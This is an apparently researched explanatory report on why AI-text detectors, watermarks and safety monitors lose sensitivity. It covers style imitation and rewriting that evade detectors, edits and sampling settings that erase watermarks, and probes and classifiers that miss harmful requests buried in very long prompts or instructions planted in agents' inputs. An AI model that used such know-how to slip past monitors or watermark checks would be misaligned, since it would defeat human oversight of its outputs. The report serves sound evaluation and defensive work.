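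The company's own tests do not show this. *Pangram 3.3* (Masrour, Spero and colleagues, 2026), the published description of the product, reports that the detector missed 0.00% of 48,443 AI-generated academic texts.

### Tests in which detection held up

Several independent tests agree more with the company than with the PNAS experiment. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) compared Pangram with two other commercial detectors, GPTZero and Originality.ai, and an open-source one. The 1,992 passages covered six kinds of everyday writing, including news, novels, reviews and résumés, and the AI passages came from four models that were recent in August 2025. On passages of medium length or longer, Pangram almost never mistook human writing for AI writing or AI writing for human writing, and its results were stable across the four models.

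Epoch AI, a research organization, tested the same three commercial products in the versions available in June 2026, including Pangram 3.3.2. It collected passages of about 500 words by 99 writers of blogs, fiction and scientific papers. It gave five passages by each writer to three new models (Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) and asked each model for a new piece in the same style. Each model also wrote a piece on the same topic from a short, plain prompt. This produced 297 style imitations and 297 pieces from plain prompts.

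Of the 297 plainly prompted passages, Pangram missed none, Originality.ai missed one and GPTZero missed two (0.7%). Of the imitations, Pangram missed 30, GPTZero 32 and Originality.ai 53, an average of about 13% by the calculation in The Decoder's *AI text detectors struggle when language models mimic an author's style*. The three detectors missed imitations of scientific writing most often, at rates between 24% and 29%. Pangram missed 16 of the 33 written by Gemini.

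*Synthetic Sources?* (2026) gives similar results for ordinary generation. Pangram and GPTZero caught all 200 texts that its researchers generated with three recent models, and flagged none of 200 human texts. With only 200 generated texts, a perfect score is still compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 1.8%.

Researchers have also held out a generator on purpose. Tolstykh, Tsybina and colleagues (2025), in *LLMTrace*, collected English and Russian texts from 38 models and trained a detector with one whole model family missing from the training data. They repeated this for three families:

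| Family left out | Sensitivity with the family in training | Sensitivity without it |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 94.1% | 94.7% |
| Mistral | 85.9% | 84.6% |
| Llama | 93.4% | 93.2% |

All these figures are at a false positive rate of 1%, and the differences are negligible.

Tolstykh and colleagues also tested how well detectors locate the AI-written parts of a mixed text, and newer generators even seemed easier to detect on this task. They regard this as an artefact, because the oldest generators in their test set were also small open-source models, which were hard to detect for other reasons. Their LLMTrace results therefore show no sign that newer generators are harder to detect, but they aren't good evidence that newer generators are easier to detect either.

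*Unchecked or Falsely Accused?* (2026), a study of detectors for Kazakh, obtained a similar result. A detector trained without one of four generators still caught at least 94.4% of that generator's text, whichever one was left out. But detection did not transfer well to models built specifically for Kazakh. Adding text from two such models to the training data, with lengths matched to the rest, caused sensitivity to the original generators to collapse.

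### Generating, imitating and rewriting

The Epoch AI test and the PNAS experiment used the same version of Pangram, so changes to the product can't explain the different results. The two studies gave the language models very different tasks.

| What the model did | Missed by Pangram 3.3.2 |
|---|---|
| Wrote a passage from a short prompt | 0 of 297 |
| Imitated an author, all genres | 30 of 297 (10%) |
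| Imitated a scientist | 25 of 99 (25%) |
| Rewrote a scientific abstract | About 32%, averaged over 23 versions |

A model that writes from a short prompt chooses the content, the order and the wording, and each choice can leave a trace. A model imitating an author still chooses the content but has examples of style to follow. When a model rewrites a person's text, the person has already chosen the content, the technical terms and the numbers. The PNAS rewrites kept on average 70% to 87% of the capitalized terms in the original and 75% to 90% of the numbers, depending on the version. A rewrite therefore probably contains fewer traces for a detector to find.

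Some evidence for this comes from the PNAS experiment, where Nakajima and Mizuno repeated part of their work with other instructions. They used 500 abstracts and detectors trained on the same model version they were tested on. Median sensitivity was 97.3% with the original procedure of making a list and writing from it. It was 88.1% when they asked the model to rewrite the paragraph in academic language, and 75.9% when they asked only for better clarity and coherence. Lighter editing presumably leaves more human wording in place. It's debatable whether a detector should flag an abstract that a model has only polished, and journals differ in how much help they allow.

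The two Pangram tests aren't perfectly comparable, because they used passages of different lengths from different models. They also scored misses differently, and using the same rule for both would widen the gap. Epoch AI counted a "Mixed" verdict as a miss and reported that Pangram missed 10.1% of imitations. Nakajima and Mizuno counted a miss only when Pangram called a rewrite fully human. Under that rule, Epoch AI's figure would have been 6.1%.

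The difference in task explains much of the large gap between Pangram's results in the two tests. It does not explain the sharp drops in detection at GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer, because every model in the PNAS experiment had the same instructions. The drops also occurred with the two alternative instructions, where detectors trained on past versions caught 5.8% and 7.9% of the GPT-5 rewrites, compared with more than 93% for detectors trained on GPT-5.

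Timing is the better explanation. To see a collapse, a researcher has to test an old detector on a later generation of models, and none of the tests in which detectors held up clearly did so. Jabarian and Imas tested detectors on models that were on the market at the same time. Tolstykh and colleagues left three model families out of the training data, but the data still included other models from the same period. In the PNAS experiment, detection also often carried over between models of the same age.

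Epoch AI tested Pangram a few weeks after an update meant to improve its detection of text from new models. When it announced the update, version 3.3, on May 13, 2026, Pangram (2026) acknowledged that its detector had been labelling some text from the latest OpenAI and Anthropic models as human. Pangram reported that the update improved detection of unedited text threefold for GPT-5.5 Pro and more than fourfold for Claude Opus 4.7.

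In February 2026, Pangram had already reported that users had found misses on Claude Opus 4.6 and that it had regenerated its training data with that model. Pangram's earlier post, *Can AI Detectors Catch GPT-4.5?*, claims that the detector caught GPT-4.5 text without any retraining. The company's record thus resembles the PNAS experiment, in that some releases caused trouble and others did not. It also suggests that detectors can miss even ordinary text from a new model. But the company doesn't give the underlying miss rates, so a fourfold improvement could mean a fall from 80% to 20% or from 4% to 1%.

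### Pangram's successor

Pangram 4 is six times larger than its predecessor, according to The Decoder's *Pangram says its new AI text detector makes only one mistake*. In the company's own tests, it caught 99.66% of AI text and wrongly flagged 0.0041% of human text.

Outside tests confirm the low false positive rate. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) ran Pangram 4 on 20,100 web pages from a control period, when AI-written pages should have been very rare, and the detector flagged two. Its sensitivity varies much more. On the same study's benchmark of non-English texts, it was 70.8%, far below the company's figure but nearly twice the 36.3% that an open-source detector achieved there. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI* (2026) tested a minor update, Pangram 4.1, which caught 96.7% of fully AI-written documents with a false positive rate of 0.00%.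 That is a good result, but the 3.3% it missed is about ten times the miss rate the company reported for version 4.

*SnapJudge* (2026), which presents a rival detector for math-heavy scientific text, reports the worst figures. It also tests OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, which came out while the paper was being prepared. Pangram 4 labelled at most a quarter of the passages from either model as AI or mixed, and 10.8% of the mathematical proofs by GPT-6 Astra.

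Mathematics may be difficult for Pangram regardless of which model wrote it. Masrour and colleagues report that version 3.3 was more likely to raise false flags on some material, including dense equations, and a vendor that wants to avoid them may accept more misses there. But the detectors in *SnapJudge*, built for this kind of text, also did clearly worse on the two new models than on older ones. With a threshold set for a false positive rate of 0.005%, they caught 27.4% of the GPT-6 Astra proofs. After retraining with 1,150 passages from the two new models, about 1.5% of the training data, they caught 64.5%. At least part of the difficulty therefore came from the new models rather than the mathematics.

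None of these tests repeats the PNAS experiment with the new product, so it remains unclear whether Pangram 4 would catch the Muse-Glimmer rewrites that its predecessor missed.

### Images, audio and video

Detectors of synthetic images, voices and video also encounter generators released after they were trained. Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues (2025) built *Deepfake-Eval-2024* from material that circulated on social media or that users submitted to a detection platform during 2024. It contains 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images. The AUC of leading open-source detectors was 50% lower for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images than on older benchmarks. A drop of that size would take a nearly perfect detector close to guessing. Commercial detectors, and open-source ones retrained on the new material, did better but did not match human forensic analysts.

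New generators are only one possible reason for the fall. The 2024 material came from 88 websites in 52 languages, and platforms often compress or resize what people upload. Many older benchmarks instead use files that researchers produced under controlled conditions. Some of these detectors might have done just as badly on social media material in the year they were released. To separate the two effects, researchers would need to pass the same source material through a series of generators in order of release, as Nakajima and Mizuno did for text.

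## How does a watermark become harder to detect in ordinary use?

The text detectors that failed on GPT-5 and Muse-Glimmer had learned the vocabulary of older models. A watermark detector instead checks for a signal that the company running the model puts into the text. It can therefore work on a new model from the day of release, even if the model's style is completely different, as long as the company marks the text in the same way. But ordinary editing weakens the signal, short or predictable passages carry little of it, and some AI text is never watermarked.

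Anthropic announced a text watermark in August 2026 and OpenAI in October, both to comply with the EU's AI Act.

### Counting the favoured tokens

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software that runs it draws one at random according to those probabilities.

In the simplest kind of watermark, the software combines a secret key with the last few tokens to produce pseudorandom numbers. These look random, but anyone with the same key and tokens can reproduce them. The software uses the numbers to select part of the vocabulary, say half, as the "green list" for the next position. It then slightly raises the probability of every green token before it picks the next token.

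The detector needs the key and the text, but not the model. At each position it works out the green list from the key and the preceding tokens, then checks whether the next token is on it. Unmarked text also contains green tokens by chance. If g is the share expected by chance, a text of T tokens should contain about gT of them. When the detector counts G green tokens, the score is

z = (G − gT) / √(T g (1 − g)).

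The denominator is the standard deviation of G in unmarked text. For such text, z roughly follows a bell curve centered on zero and exceeds 2.33 about 1% of the time, which is the false positive rate at that threshold.

For example, suppose a passage has 400 tokens, g = 0.5, and a watermark that has raised the share of green tokens to 62%. Then G is 248, where chance would give 200, the denominator is 10, and z is 4.8. If the scores of other passages with an equally strong watermark vary around 4.8 with a standard deviation of 1, the detector catches about 99% of them.

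With the share of green tokens held at 62%, z grows with the square root of the length:

| Tokens in the passage | Average z | Passages detected |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.7 | 26% |
| 100 | 2.4 | 53% |
| 200 | 3.4 | 86% |
| 400 | 4.8 | 99% |

### SynthID-Text and textGrain

Green lists change what the model writes by making green tokens more likely. *Keyrings and TextOrca*, the French AI company Mistral's description of its own watermark, contrasts them with "distortion-free" schemes, which leave the probabilities alone and change only the source of the random numbers used to pick each token. If the model gives "overcast" and "grey" equal chances, each still comes up half the time over many contexts, but the key and the preceding words determine which one appears in a particular sentence.

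Scott Aaronson proposed an early scheme of this kind at OpenAI in 2022. It uses a sampling method called Gumbel-max, which adds a keyed random number to the logarithm of each token's probability and picks the token with the highest total. The random numbers follow the Gumbel distribution, so each token is picked exactly as often as its probability requires. According to Aaronson's *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking*, this scheme is the basis for SynthID-Text, which Google DeepMind published in 2024. SynthID-Text draws several candidate tokens from the model's probabilities and chooses among them in a knockout tournament, with keyed random numbers deciding each round. The detector combines the keyed numbers for the tokens in a text and checks whether they are higher than expected by chance. Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text, according to Anthropic's *How Claude’s text watermark works* (2026).

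With a fixed key, a Gumbel-max watermark always selects the same next token in the same context, so a user who repeats a prompt gets the same answer word for word. textGrain, OpenAI's watermark, is designed to avoid this by limiting how much of the choice the key controls. The limit is set by an "entropy budget" β between 0 and 1. Entropy measures how unpredictable the next token is, and β is the largest share of it that the watermark may use up, averaged over possible keys. At β = 0 the text is unmarked, and a higher β gives a stronger signal but less variety.

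A Chinese article about OpenAI's technical report, 机器之心's *给ChatGPT打水印的人，是「统计学诺奖」得主苏炜杰* (2026), works through an example. After "The morning was", the model gives "warm" a probability of 0.30, "cold" 0.25, "mild" 0.15, and "calm", "sunny" and "bright" 0.10 each. The key sorts these words into blocks:

| Block | Original probability | Probability after the key is applied |
|---|---|---|
| warm, calm | 0.40 | 0.04 |
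| cold, sunny | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| mild, bright | 0.25 | 0.27 |

The software computes a table from the key and the budget, then uses the key to choose the column that gives the new probabilities. It draws a block, then a word from that block in the original proportions. The probability of "cold" rises from 0.25 to about 0.49, and that of "warm" falls from 0.30 to about 0.03. A different key or context would favour different blocks, and the changes cancel out on average.

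For each token, the textGrain detector uses the key to look up a number Yₜ between 0 and 1 for the block that contains it. In unmarked text all values of Yₜ are equally likely, while in marked text they tend to be high. *textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee, 2026) defines the score as the sum of −log(1 − Yₜ) over all tokens. Each term averages 1 in unmarked text. For 400 tokens, a false positive rate of 1% puts the threshold at about 448, or 1.12 per token.

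### What editing does to the signal

When someone replaces a token, the new token's contribution to the score is random. The contributions of the tokens just after it also become random, because the detector combines the key with the preceding words, and those have changed.

Suppose each token's signal in the green-list illustration depends on the four tokens before it. The signal at a position survives only if all five tokens are unchanged. If people replace 10% of the tokens at random, the signal survives at 0.9⁵, or 59%, of the positions. If they replace 25%, it survives at 0.75⁵, or 24%.

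| Tokens replaced | Signal left | Average z | Passages detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 4.8 | 99% |
| 10%, scattered at random | 59% | 2.8 | 69% |
| 25%, scattered at random | 24% | 1.1 | 12% |
| 25%, in one continuous block | 74% | 3.6 | 89% |

OpenAI's own tests of textGrain show similar losses. Desmarais reports in *AI Text Watermarking May Not Be Able to Meet the E.U.’s New Rules* that replacing 10% of the words in 400-token passages with synonyms reduced detection from 92% to 66%, and replacing up to 25% reduced it to 17%. The same bell-curve arithmetic suggests that the first change removed about 27% of the signal and the second about 63%, both far more than the share of words replaced. Xiang Li, a co-author of the technical report, told Desmarais that changing one word can disrupt the signal at several positions because the watermark depends on preceding tokens.

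Synonym replacement is a convenient laboratory test, but most people don't edit that way. Someone who rewrites the opening of an email and leaves the rest weakens the watermark much less than someone who changes every fourth word, as the last row of the table shows. But people also translate text or reword it throughout, which removes most of the signal. Anthropic expects its own watermark to survive light editing but not a rewrite in which every word changes.

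People can also weaken the signal by adding unmarked text, even if they leave the marked words unchanged. If a student pastes the 400-token passage into an essay and adds 1,200 tokens of their own, the essay has about 848 green tokens out of 1,600, against 800 expected by chance. The average z is then 2.4, and the detector flags only about 53% of such essays unless it also searches for marked sections within the essay.

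A gradual change in editing habits produces sensitivity drift, even when no one intends to deceive. Suppose a magazine receives 400-token passages, and the share with 10% of tokens replaced grows from 20% to 60%, while the rest arrive unedited. In the illustration, average sensitivity falls from 93% to 81% solely because the mix of passages changes, while the watermark, detector and threshold stay the same. With OpenAI's measured rates of 92% for unedited passages and 66% for edited ones, it would fall from 87% to 76%.

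### Short passages and predictable words

In OpenAI's published tests, the detector found the watermark in about 80% of 200-token passages (roughly 150 words) and about 95% of 400-token passages, at a target false positive rate of 1%. The tests used psychology questions from ELI5, a collection of questions and answers from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations.

OpenAI's test suggests that some passages carry much less signal per token than others, even within one subject. If the signal were equally strong in every passage, a detector that caught 80% of passages at 200 tokens would catch about 98% at 400, but the improvement in the test was smaller.

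Differences between subjects are larger. OpenAI described detection rates as "substantially lower" where word choice is less flexible, as in mathematics, but the text of its announcement gives no percentage (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change*). Cybernews' *OpenAI will watermark ChatGPT texts in EU, but there’s a catch* gives cooking recipes as another example. If users switched from asking about psychology to asking for recipes, the detector's overall sensitivity would fall even if they didn't edit the text.

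A watermark can only work where the model has a choice of words, so it is harder to detect in text that leaves few choices. In Anthropic's example, a sentence about Isaac Newton's most famous work has reached the word *Principia*, and the next word has to be "Mathematica", so the watermark key cannot affect it. Computer code also tends to carry a weaker signal because much of it has to be exact, although comments leave more freedom. When Claude corrects only the grammar of a person's draft, only those few corrections can carry the watermark.

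The ELI5 figures are for English, so they don't show how well textGrain works in other languages. Dominik Macko, a researcher at the Kempelen Institute of Intelligent Technologies in Slovakia, told Desmarais that his team planned to test it across languages, subjects and text lengths. The team had just gained access to the detector and had not started testing.

Newer models could cause the same problem if their word choices are more predictable. In the green-list illustration, a model that produced 58% green tokens instead of 62% would have an average z of 3.2, and sensitivity would fall from 99% to 81%. In textGrain, β is defined as a share of the model's entropy, so if the entropy halves, the amount the watermark may use also halves.

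Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee have worked out mathematically how editing and predictability combine. Let n be the number of tokens, ε the share of positions where the watermark survives editing, and Δ the model's uncertainty, defined as 1 minus the probability of its most likely next token. They let ε shrink in proportion to n⁻ᵖ and Δ in proportion to n⁻ᑫ as texts get longer, so a larger p means heavier editing and a larger q means more predictable text. With a fixed number of columns and a budget that does not shrink towards zero, a textGrain watermark is detectable in the long run if

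p + q < 1/2,

whereas a Gumbel-max watermark is detectable if

2p + q < 1.

The number of tokens a detector needs is roughly proportional to 1/(ε²Δ²) for textGrain and 1/(ε²Δ) for Gumbel-max, where ε is the share of positions where the mark survives and Δ reflects how uncertain the model is about the next token. If editing halves ε, both need texts four times as long. If Δ halves, Gumbel-max needs texts twice as long, but textGrain needs them four times as long. textGrain therefore loses more sensitivity than Gumbel-max if models become more predictable.

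These results apply to very long texts and don't predict the detection rate for a 400-token passage. They also don't mean that preserving variety must make detection harder. Bhattacharyya and Bonnerjee built another scheme that gives up the same amount of entropy and remains detectable in a case where textGrain does not. They attribute the difference to the limited number of columns textGrain uses.

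The differences in vocabulary that Nakajima and Mizuno measured don't show whether newer models are more predictable, because a model can change the words it uses most often without its next word becoming more predictable. To find out, a company would have to watermark text from successive models with the same settings and compare detection rates on the same prompts.

All the detection rates so far come from tests on prepared text, not from tracking a watermark in ordinary use. Google did run a live experiment with SynthID-Text, sending part of its Gemini chatbot's traffic to a watermarked model. According to Anthropic, Google compared how often users gave a thumbs-up or thumbs-down and found no significant difference. This is evidence about the quality of the watermarked text, but it doesn't show how much of that text a detector would still recognize after people had used it.

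### Text that never had a mark

A watermark detector's sensitivity depends on whether it is measured against watermarked text or all AI-written text. A publisher or teacher usually wants to know whether a model wrote something, so every AI text without a watermark counts as a miss. If 60% of the AI text that reaches a publisher is watermarked and the detector finds 95% of the watermarks, its sensitivity to AI text is 57%.

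Here there is evidence from live services, because companies publish which products carry marks. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* listed 19 models in early December 2026:

| Claude models | Text watermark |
|---|---|
| Fable 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Mythos 5, 5.1 and 5.2; Opus 4.7, 4.8, 5 and 5.5; Sonnet 5 and 5.5; Haiku 5.5 | Supported, with no exception for sampling settings |
| Opus 3, 4.5 and 4.6; Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6; Haiku 4.5 | Supported, but may be unreliable if temperature, top_p or top_k is not at its default |

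Temperature, top_k and top_p control how the software draws tokens. A low temperature makes likely tokens even more likely, and at zero the software always takes the most likely one, so a watermark has no randomness to use. Top_k limits the draw to the k most likely tokens, and top_p limits it to the smallest group of tokens whose combined probability reaches p. Anthropic does not explain the exception, but lowering any of the three settings makes the draw more predictable, so the key has less influence on which token is chosen.

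Developers often choose settings such as temperature for a whole application, so one change can affect a lot of text. Suppose a company uses Claude Haiku 4.5, and the share of its text generated at a temperature of zero rises from 10% to 40%. If the detector catches none of that text and 95% of the rest, its sensitivity falls from about 86% to 57%.

Coverage can also improve over time. In August, Anthropic promised marks for future models and said it was working on older ones. By December, its list included the older Opus 3. However, text that a model generated before it supported marking stays unmarked, so the share of such text among what a detector checks should shrink only as newer text replaces it.

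Anthropic applies its watermark worldwide. OpenAI marks ChatGPT and Codex text only for eligible users in the EU, in a rollout over several weeks from October 5, and lets developers elsewhere turn the watermark on for selected models. An essay that ChatGPT wrote for a user in Paris may therefore carry a watermark that one written for a user in New York lacks. If a publisher receives both, the share of ChatGPT text it can detect by watermark will depend on the share of its contributors who live in the EU.

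Whoever runs an open-weight model also controls whether its text is watermarked. SynthID-Text, which Google has made freely available, is a "logits processor", software that adjusts the model's scores for possible next tokens before one is sampled. A developer who downloads a model and runs it without the processor gets unmarked text, even if they never intended to remove a watermark.

A watermark of this kind comes from the draw, so it need not be affected by fine-tuning (further training on new examples) or quantising (storing the model's weights with less precision so that it runs on cheaper hardware). If the developer keeps the processor running with the same key, the detector should still find the signal. Fine-tuning may weaken the signal indirectly by making the model more predictable, for example if the new examples are customer-service replies that all follow one template.

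A watermark is more likely to weaken if the developer trained it into the model's weights instead of adding it with separate software, because fine-tuning and quantising change the weights that produce it. How much signal remains depends on the model and the change, so the original developer's test result does not apply to modified copies.

### Keys and detector versions

A detector can find only watermarks made with a key it has. Anthropic acknowledges that its detector can't determine whether another company's model wrote a text, even if that model also uses a watermark. The same problem arises within a company if it changes keys and the detector doesn't have the new one. The detector then can't distinguish newly marked text from unmarked text, so its sensitivity to the new text falls to about its false positive rate.

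The loss of detection can be partial if a company uses several keys. Mistral's system, for instance, picks one of a set of hidden "keyrings" for each request so that repeated prompts give varied answers. If a company used four keyrings equally often and replaced one without updating the detector, a detection rate of 95% of marked text would fall to about 71%.

Each old key kept in the detector adds another chance of a false match. To hold the overall false positive rate at 1% while trying ten keys, a green-list detector would have to allow only about 0.1% for each key, which raises the threshold from 2.33 to 3.09. In the illustration, sensitivity falls from 99% to 96% for unedited passages and from 69% to 40% for passages with 10% of their tokens replaced.

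These effects are inferred from how the schemes work, not measured. There is better evidence that the choice of detector affects sensitivity even when the key is right. Mistral reports that its own detector, TextOrca, found more of the responses marked with a different watermark, TextSeal, than TextSeal's official detector did. Both detectors were run on the same text, so a service that switched from one to the other would change its sensitivity even if what people wrote stayed the same.

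Mistral reports that its watermark is detectable in 91% to 95% of 256-token responses at a false positive rate of 0.1%, a higher rate than SynthID-Text or textGrain achieved for a similar loss of variety. OpenAI reported that textGrain matched or exceeded the alternatives it tried, including SynthID-Text. Each company ran its own comparison, and the results depend on the model, the prompts and the strength of each watermark, so the difference between Mistral's 91% to 95% and OpenAI's 80% at 200 tokens is not a reliable measure of the gap between the two schemes.

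### Images that platforms process

Images can be marked with a signed label in the file's metadata, a watermark in the pixels, or both. The label is usually in the C2PA format, an industry standard for recording where a file came from. OpenAI began using both kinds of mark on its images in May 2026, with SynthID as the watermark.

A label attached to an AI-generated file is easy to lose. Anthropic, which attaches such labels to files that Claude produces, warns that converting a file, saving it again or taking a screenshot can remove them. If unlabelled screenshots grew from 10% to 30% of the AI images that reach a photo-sharing site, the maximum share of those images that a check relying only on labels could find would fall from 90% to 70%.

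A watermark in the pixels can survive a screenshot, but processing may still weaken it. Compression discards fine detail and resizing blends or drops pixels, so both can remove part of the signal. Designers can prepare a watermark for the processing they expect, but they can't know how a platform will process images two years later or how many times users will pass an image between services.

A photo-sharing site could make its own watermark detector less sensitive by compressing uploads more heavily and running the detector on the compressed copies. Sensitivity could fall on the day of the change. Checking the original uploads would avoid that, but it wouldn't help with images that other platforms had already processed. Laboratory tests can show how much a given compression setting reduces sensitivity, but a record of sensitivity over time would also need to track which settings real images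 go through and how often.

### What EU law requires

Article 50 of the AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark its output in a machine-readable format so that others can detect it as artificial. The rule has applied since August 2, 2026. Providers already on the market had until December 2, 2026, to comply, according to Engadget's *OpenAI will add a digital watermark to text and code*.

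Article 50 requires providers' methods to be effective, robust, reliable and interoperable, but only "as far as this is technically feasible". It sets no minimum detection rate and no schedule for repeating tests. In May, the European Commission (2026) published a study that defines the terms more closely. Effectiveness is how well a technique distinguishes AI text from human text, and robustness includes resilience to editing. Reliability covers how consistently a technique marks text across purposes and subjects and how hard the mark is to forge. None of these definitions covers whether detection is still as good a year after launch.

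The Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content, which the Commission published in June 2026, gives providers a voluntary way to show that they comply. About 190 organizations, including Anthropic, had signed it by the time Anthropic announced its watermark. Desmarais reports that the Code makes imperceptible watermarks a basic requirement but exempts outputs shorter than 200 tokens. The exemption is sensible because short texts carry little signal, but it lets a service produce more unmarked text if its users move towards brief replies.

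Thomas Souverain, an AI ethics researcher in Paris, told Desmarais that the Act is open to interpretation. Desmarais adds that its criteria still lack measurable thresholds, so it is too early to judge whether textGrain meets them. Any threshold would also have to specify the test conditions, because OpenAI's results depend heavily on text length, subject and editing.

Outsiders have only limited access to text watermark detectors so far. OpenAI gives its detector only to approved researchers and expert organizations. Anthropic offers its own in a private preview to groups such as regulators, fact-checkers and independent researchers, and to some businesses that need to check their own Claude output. OpenAI restricted access partly because of the risk that its detector would miss watermarks or produce false positives. OpenAI's *Our approach to EU text provenance rules* calls text watermarking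 and detection "early technologies with significant limitations".

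## How do safety classifiers and monitors of language models go out of date?

Safety classifiers and monitors learn from examples what harmful requests, harmful answers or misbehaving agents look like because, unlike watermark detectors, they have no deliberately placed signal to detect. Their sensitivity falls when real cases stop resembling those examples.

Companies attach these detectors at four points. Some check the user's prompt before the model answers, and some check the answer. Others check the reasoning that many recent models write out before answering. Others, called probes, check the model's activations, the long lists of numbers it computes for each token.

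A text classifier such as Meta's Llama Guard works with any language model, so a company can keep the classifier when it changes the model. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, or a closely related one, but it is cheaper to run. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) points out that the model computes its activations anyway, whereas checking everything with a second, equally capable model could double the cost.

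| What the detector reads | What can change while the detector stays the same |
|---|---|
| Prompts | The topics, languages, length and format of what users send |
| Outputs | The same, plus how the monitored model words its answers |
| Written reasoning | The same, plus how much of its reasoning the model writes down |
| Activations | The topics, languages, length and format of the text, plus how the model represents that text internally |

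### Longer prompts

Kramár and colleagues at Google DeepMind built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and conversations, because training on long ones took 22 times the computing resources. They set each threshold using other short prompts. They tested the probes on harmful requests that came with large amounts of source code. Harmless test prompts of the same type averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

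| Detector | Short harmful prompts missed | Long harmful prompts missed | Long harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention probe | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |
| Attention probe with a rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite as a classifier | 11.4% | 55.4% | 0.2% |
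| Gemini 2.5 Flash as a classifier | 8.6% | 6.1% | 0.7% |

The linear probe's sensitivity fell from 86% to less than 1%. The probe averages its scores over every token in the prompt, so the other tokens in a long prompt can outweigh those of a harmful request. Suppose the tokens of a harmful request score 3, all other tokens score −1, and the probe flags any prompt that averages above 0. A 200-token request in a 500-token prompt gives an average of 0.6, so the probe flags it. The same request in a 900,000-token prompt gives an average of about −0.999, so the probe misses it.

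An attention probe gives more weight to tokens that look relevant, but hundreds of thousands of slightly relevant tokens can still outweigh 200 highly relevant ones. A probe that uses only the highest-scoring tokens avoids this problem, but a long prompt then has more chances to trigger a false flag. One such probe missed none of the long harmful prompts but flagged 44% of the harmless ones. The rolling-window probe is a compromise that uses the highest average over any ten consecutive tokens.

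The two probes that failed flagged almost no harmless long prompts, so an operator monitoring false flags would not have noticed the failure. If long prompts grew from none to 20% of the harmful traffic, the attention probe's overall sensitivity would fall from 90% to about 74%.

These figures come from development tests, not from Gemini's deployed probes. They show what would happen to a probe built for short prompts if users started pasting in whole code repositories. Google used the findings when it deployed probes.

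Some of the probes' weakness in the same tests was there from the start. The linear probe missed 63% of cases in which harmful intent emerged only over several turns of conversation, and the rolling-window probe missed 26%, even though the training data for both included such conversations.

### New wording, new languages and agents

A probe can also lose sensitivity when prompts stay short but come from different people. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which safe and unsafe requests share alarming words. In one pair, the safe request is about how to kill a Python process and the unsafe one is about how to kill a person.

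Tsatsos set the thresholds of probes for four models to catch 90% of the unsafe XSTest prompts. At those thresholds, the probes caught only 19%, 22%, 22% and 34% of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench, a benchmark by other researchers. The models were the same, but the probes gave the toxic prompts lower scores.

A new threshold would recover only part of that loss, because the probes also separated safe and unsafe prompts less well on OR-Bench, with AUCs of 0.67 to 0.84, compared with 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest. Some of the difference may arise because the two benchmarks define an unsafe prompt differently.

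Detectors can also lose sensitivity when the language of the prompts changes, even if the detectors are large language models. Leong had GPT-4o mini rate 49 harmful prompts in English and in Spanish. It flagged 41 of the English versions (84%) and 31 of the Spanish ones (63%). In a similar test of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the drop was about 20 percentage points for Mandarin and 8 for Arabic. At GPT-4o mini's rates, sensitivity would fall from about 82% to 76% if the Spanish share of a service's harmful prompts rose from 10% to 40%. The samples are small, so these figures are rough.

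Agents produce a different kind of text, which includes tool calls, file contents and web pages, and their actions can break the rules without any offensive or dangerous wording. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) tested Llama-Guard-3-8B on a curated set of violations and on AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel, banking and messaging tasks with instructions planted in the material the agent reads. The classifier flagged 85% of the curated violations but only 54% of the planted instructions. Its false positive rates were almost the same, at 9% and 10%.

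The paper attributes the gap to Llama Guard's list of harms, which covers harmful content and only partly overlaps with what an agent must not do. The 54% figure is imprecise because the AgentDojo suites in the paper contain only 35 planted instructions. But a company that moved from a chatbot to an agent and kept its classifier would have good reason to expect a loss of detection sensitivity.

A new rule in the usage policy can create the same mismatch even if traffic doesn't change, as the wider harassment rule did on the messaging service.

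### Updating the model but not the probe

A linear probe computes

score = w · x + b,

where x is the vector of activations for an item, w holds the weights learned in training and b is a constant. When developers update the monitored model, the same prompt produces a different x, while w, b and the threshold stay as they were.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, report that very small changes in a model's activations can ruin a classifier trained on them. They ran 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, through two Qwen models. For each comment, they took the activations at the last token and scaled them to a vector of length 1. They trained a linear classifier on some of these vectors, added artificial drift to the test vectors and applied the classifier unchanged.

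According to Sahoo and colleagues, a perturbation of size 0.02 reduced the AUC from 0.85 to 0.50, which is no better than guessing. Average confidence fell by only 14%, from 0.85 to 0.73, and the classifier made 72% of its errors with a confidence above 0.8. An operator tracking average confidence would see only a moderate drop, even though the classifier had stopped working.

A linear classifier could plausibly be highly confident in wrong answers, because its confidence depends only on how far an activation vector lies from the boundary between the classes, and a change in the activations can push a vector far onto the wrong side. It is much less clear that ordinary model updates cause failures this severe.

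One problem is the size of the perturbation. Sahoo and colleagues describe 0.02 as 2% of the vector's length, or a turn of about 1°. But their random noise has a standard deviation of 0.02 in each coordinate, and the smaller model's vectors have 896 coordinates. The total length of the noise is therefore about

0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60,

or 60% of the vector's length, which turns the vector by about 31°.

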